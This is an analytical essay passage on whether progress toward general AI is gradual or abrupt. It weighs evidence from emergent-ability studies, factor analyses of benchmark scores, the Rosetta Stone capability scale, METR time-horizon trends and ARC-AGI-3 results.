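*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then the scores rose sharply. If general intelligence emerged this way, we could not tell from tests on unfinished systems that it was about to appear.

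*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the choice of score. Suppose a task has ten steps, a system has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the result. As that chance rises steadily, the system's score on the whole task can stay near zero and then climb sharply.

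| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a system must get all of them right to complete it. Raising the system's accuracy on each step from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three correct steps on average, but raises the completion rate by only 11 percentage points. Raising accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than one correct step, but raises the completion rate by more than 55 points. A researcher who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, although the system had been improving all along.

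Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the sudden rise became a smooth one. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under only two scoring rules. One gives no credit unless the whole answer matches, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks just by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

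Wei and colleagues had themselves mentioned that all-or-nothing scores might hide gradual improvement, so the two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Later work has established that such scores can make steady progress look like a jump, but not that every jump is an illusion. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's errors in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when they used smoother scores. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. They could sometimes use this to predict when larger models would acquire the ability without that training.

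A third result shows that a real jump can have a gradual cause. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network memorised its training examples early but failed on new ones until much later, when its score on them shot up. Inside the network, they found that the machinery for the general method had been growing steadily well before the score rose. Ruthenis expects the reverse, a sudden change inside the network while its visible progress is gradual.

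Smoother scores, which give partial credit, help only when examiners know what the steps are. Examiners can mark a sum digit by digit, but there is no agreed list of the steps to general intelligence, so they still have no agreed way to give credit for getting halfway. A smooth score can also overstate how useful a system is. For example, a system that gets eight of the ten digits in an account number right would score 80%, but the bank transfer would still go to the wrong account.

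The arithmetic suggests another reading of Goertzel and Wigmore's ten-component example. A system with six of the ten components, though nearly useless, may be like a model that gets six steps in ten right. The system's developers would then be making real progress, which scoring each component separately would show even if a test of the whole system did not.

### Whether abilities rise together

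If different abilities improved independently, no single number could track general progress. Psychologists use factor analysis to test whether people's abilities vary together, and the method also works on AI models. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that one factor explained 85 percent of the variation in the scores of 1,232 models on a public leaderboard. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, fitted the results from 29 models better than one did.

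The different factor counts do not seriously conflict. Many entries on a public leaderboard are adapted copies of a few base models, so a dataset of over a thousand models contains far fewer independent cases. Three factors can also overlap heavily. Zhu's 2026 analysis suggests that a strong common factor has persisted in newer models.

A common factor does not show whether progress is gradual. If ten abilities all stayed near zero for years and then jumped in the same month, a factor analysis of models from before and after the jump would find one very strong factor. To find out how ability grows, researchers need a scale that covers many years, but most benchmarks are useful for only a few.

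### A common scale for benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale by linking benchmarks that share some of the same models. If model A outscores model B on an easy test, and B outscores C on a harder one, they can compare A with C even though the two never took the same test. Their formula is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

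where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

The next table combines capability values from Ho and colleagues with two invented benchmarks. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 2.65, but one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 5.

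| Model | Capability | Score with slope 1 | Score with slope 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 26% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 36% | 6% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 47% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 50% | 50% |

The same models seem to improve gradually on one test and suddenly on another, so a jump on a single benchmark is weak evidence of a jump in general ability.

The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and set the scale's zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large set of problems modelled on Winograd schemas. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 percent of the variation on average. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.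 Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found one component for general capability and a second that Burnham called "Claudiness".

GPT-5 had the highest value in the December 2025 paper. The leading models had gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The formula contains no dates, so it does not force the values to rise in a straight line over time. A straight line did fit reasonably well, but two lines fitted better, with the rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. This acceleration matters for forecasting, but it is much smaller than the leap that Goertzel described.

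Even the change of pace is uncertain, because the researchers' method falsely detected acceleration an average of 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none. The benchmarks also lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one of them into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. The steady trend is good evidence about the abilities these tests cover, but much weaker evidence about other abilities.

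### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes skilled people. An AI system's horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% reliability. GPT-4's horizon of four minutes means that it completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes, regardless of how long GPT-4 itself took.

To find the horizon, METR's researchers give a system many tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, with p as the chance of success and t as the human time in minutes,

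log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

The horizon, the time at which p is one half, is 2^(a/b). If a is 4 and b is 1, for example, the horizon is 16 minutes, and the system completes 73 percent of eight-minute tasks and 27 percent of 32-minute ones. The odds of success fall gradually as tasks get longer, so a system that is far from completing day-long projects can still get a meaningful score.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the longest task horizon had doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. This raises the horizon's yearly growth from 3.3-fold to 10-fold. By November, public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

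Growth this fast is gradual only in that each model builds on the last without a break in the trend. At the November rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month in less than ten months. An employer who cares only about month-long projects might see AI go from useless to useful within a year.

The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly all the tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the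 doubling time by at most 10 percent.

Doubling the length of a task does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 systems' results on 228 tasks and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems could do it. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A system's time horizon, the length of task it can handle, could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in ability, while rising from 30 minutes to five hours required much more, although both are tenfold increases. Someone reading a chart of these horizons could mistake the first increase for a burst of progress.

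The trend holds up surprisingly well despite this criticism. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each system's ability without converting them into hours, and the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. But they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could level off again or rise steeply.

The trend also covers a narrow range of work. A program can check most of METR's tasks, and developers can train models directly to pass such checks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, so the speed-up might not be general. METR has started to test judgement too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff,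 who found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. This is strong evidence against using benchmark horizons to predict everyday work, but weaker evidence about ability, because an 80 percent standard is very sensitive to badly specified requests. If 15 percent of requests were impossible as written, a system would need to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent were impossible, no system could reach 80 percent at any task length.

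### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is closer than METR's tasks to the test Goertzel had in mind in 2011, because its games are unfamiliar and developers can't see the ones used for scoring. Goertzel predicted that systems would score very low until they reached a critical level of completeness, and that scores would then jump sharply. The best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September, and ARC Prize described GPT-6 Astra as "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do.

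The scoring rule exaggerates such a rise because it squares the ratio of moves. The squaring is probably not the main cause, though, since leading models that understood a game mostly played it about as efficiently as people.

On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, a benchmark with a steep slope understates progress near zero and exaggerates it near the middle. Converting each score p into log(p / (1 − p)), the quantity in METR's formula, undoes this distortion. The rise from 0.5 percent in March to 7.8 percent in July is then 2.8 units, and the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in September is 3.0. So the first rise, which few people noticed, was nearly as large as the one that made the news. The second took half as long, so progress did speed up, but it had begun well before Astra. The conversion is only approximate here, because the score measures efficiency as well as success.

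Goertzel's prediction fits the evidence less well when the earlier ARC tests are included. Scores on the three tests began rising sharply at different times, from December 2024 for ARC-AGI-1 to the second half of 2026 for ARC-AGI-3. If one critical level of completeness were responsible, all three scores should have jumped at about the same time. Scores would rise later on harder tests, as they did, if general ability increased fairly steadily. The models that scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 were also already useful for programming, unlike the nearly helpless systems in the ten-component example.

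The effect of the harness looks more like what Goertzel and Wigmore described, with one part making the others more effective. Letting a model keep its private reasoning between moves was a single change that gave it no information about the games, but it improved exploration, planning and learning. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the change also cut the number of tokens by 49 percent.

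But the models already had this part, and the standard harness took it away. Removing a part that a system has learned to rely on may do more damage than never building it, since a system that develops without it can learn other methods. Astra also partly made up for the loss by writing itself notes in its own shorthand, which recorded where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. A score of 62.7 percent without a major part is far from the collapse in the ten-component example, which suggests that a capable enough system can work around some gaps.

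### Whether an index could miss the jump

All of this evidence comes from tests that designers chose to suit the models of the day. Designers tend to drop tasks that every model passes, and they learn little from tasks that every model fails. An index built from the remaining tasks will usually rise smoothly, even if every model lacks an essential ability. When a model gains that ability, everything else could improve at once, and nothing in the earlier index would have signaled the change.

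Ho and colleagues warn that their common scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. A forecaster in March 2026 who knew only that the best model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 had no good way to tell whether the test was slightly or enormously too hard. The scale's units are also a matter of convention. Plotting the exponential of each value turns a straight line on the index into a steep curve without changing the ranking of the models.

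So an index cannot rule out a jump, but it can give some evidence against one, because forecasts from these trends have often come close. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra had decided that this was much too low, but the 27 hours that METR reported in November, on a newer set of tasks, was close to the original guess. Anyone who predicts a sudden break at some unspecified time has to explain why steady growth has been a decent guide so far.

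Roitblat and Ruthenis argue that language models are not unfinished general intelligences. If they are right, the models' smooth progress is no more relevant to AGI than the steady improvement of chess programs was. Ruthenis argues that such models only fill in templates they already have. For example, a model told that a nonsense word stands for −1 can add 3 to it because it already has a template for variables. This argument is harder to believe when a model learns the rules of hidden games in fewer moves than most successful players need, though a defender could reply that the games combine familiar ideas.

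Researchers could test the disagreement more directly by adding an ability that models have lacked, such as long-term memory storage. A developer could build a version of a model that retains what it learns for months, then compare it with the same model without that ability. If only its scores on memory tasks rose, that would favour gradual progress. If its reasoning, planning and learning on unrelated tasks all improved sharply too, that would be the best evidence yet for Goertzel's critical level.
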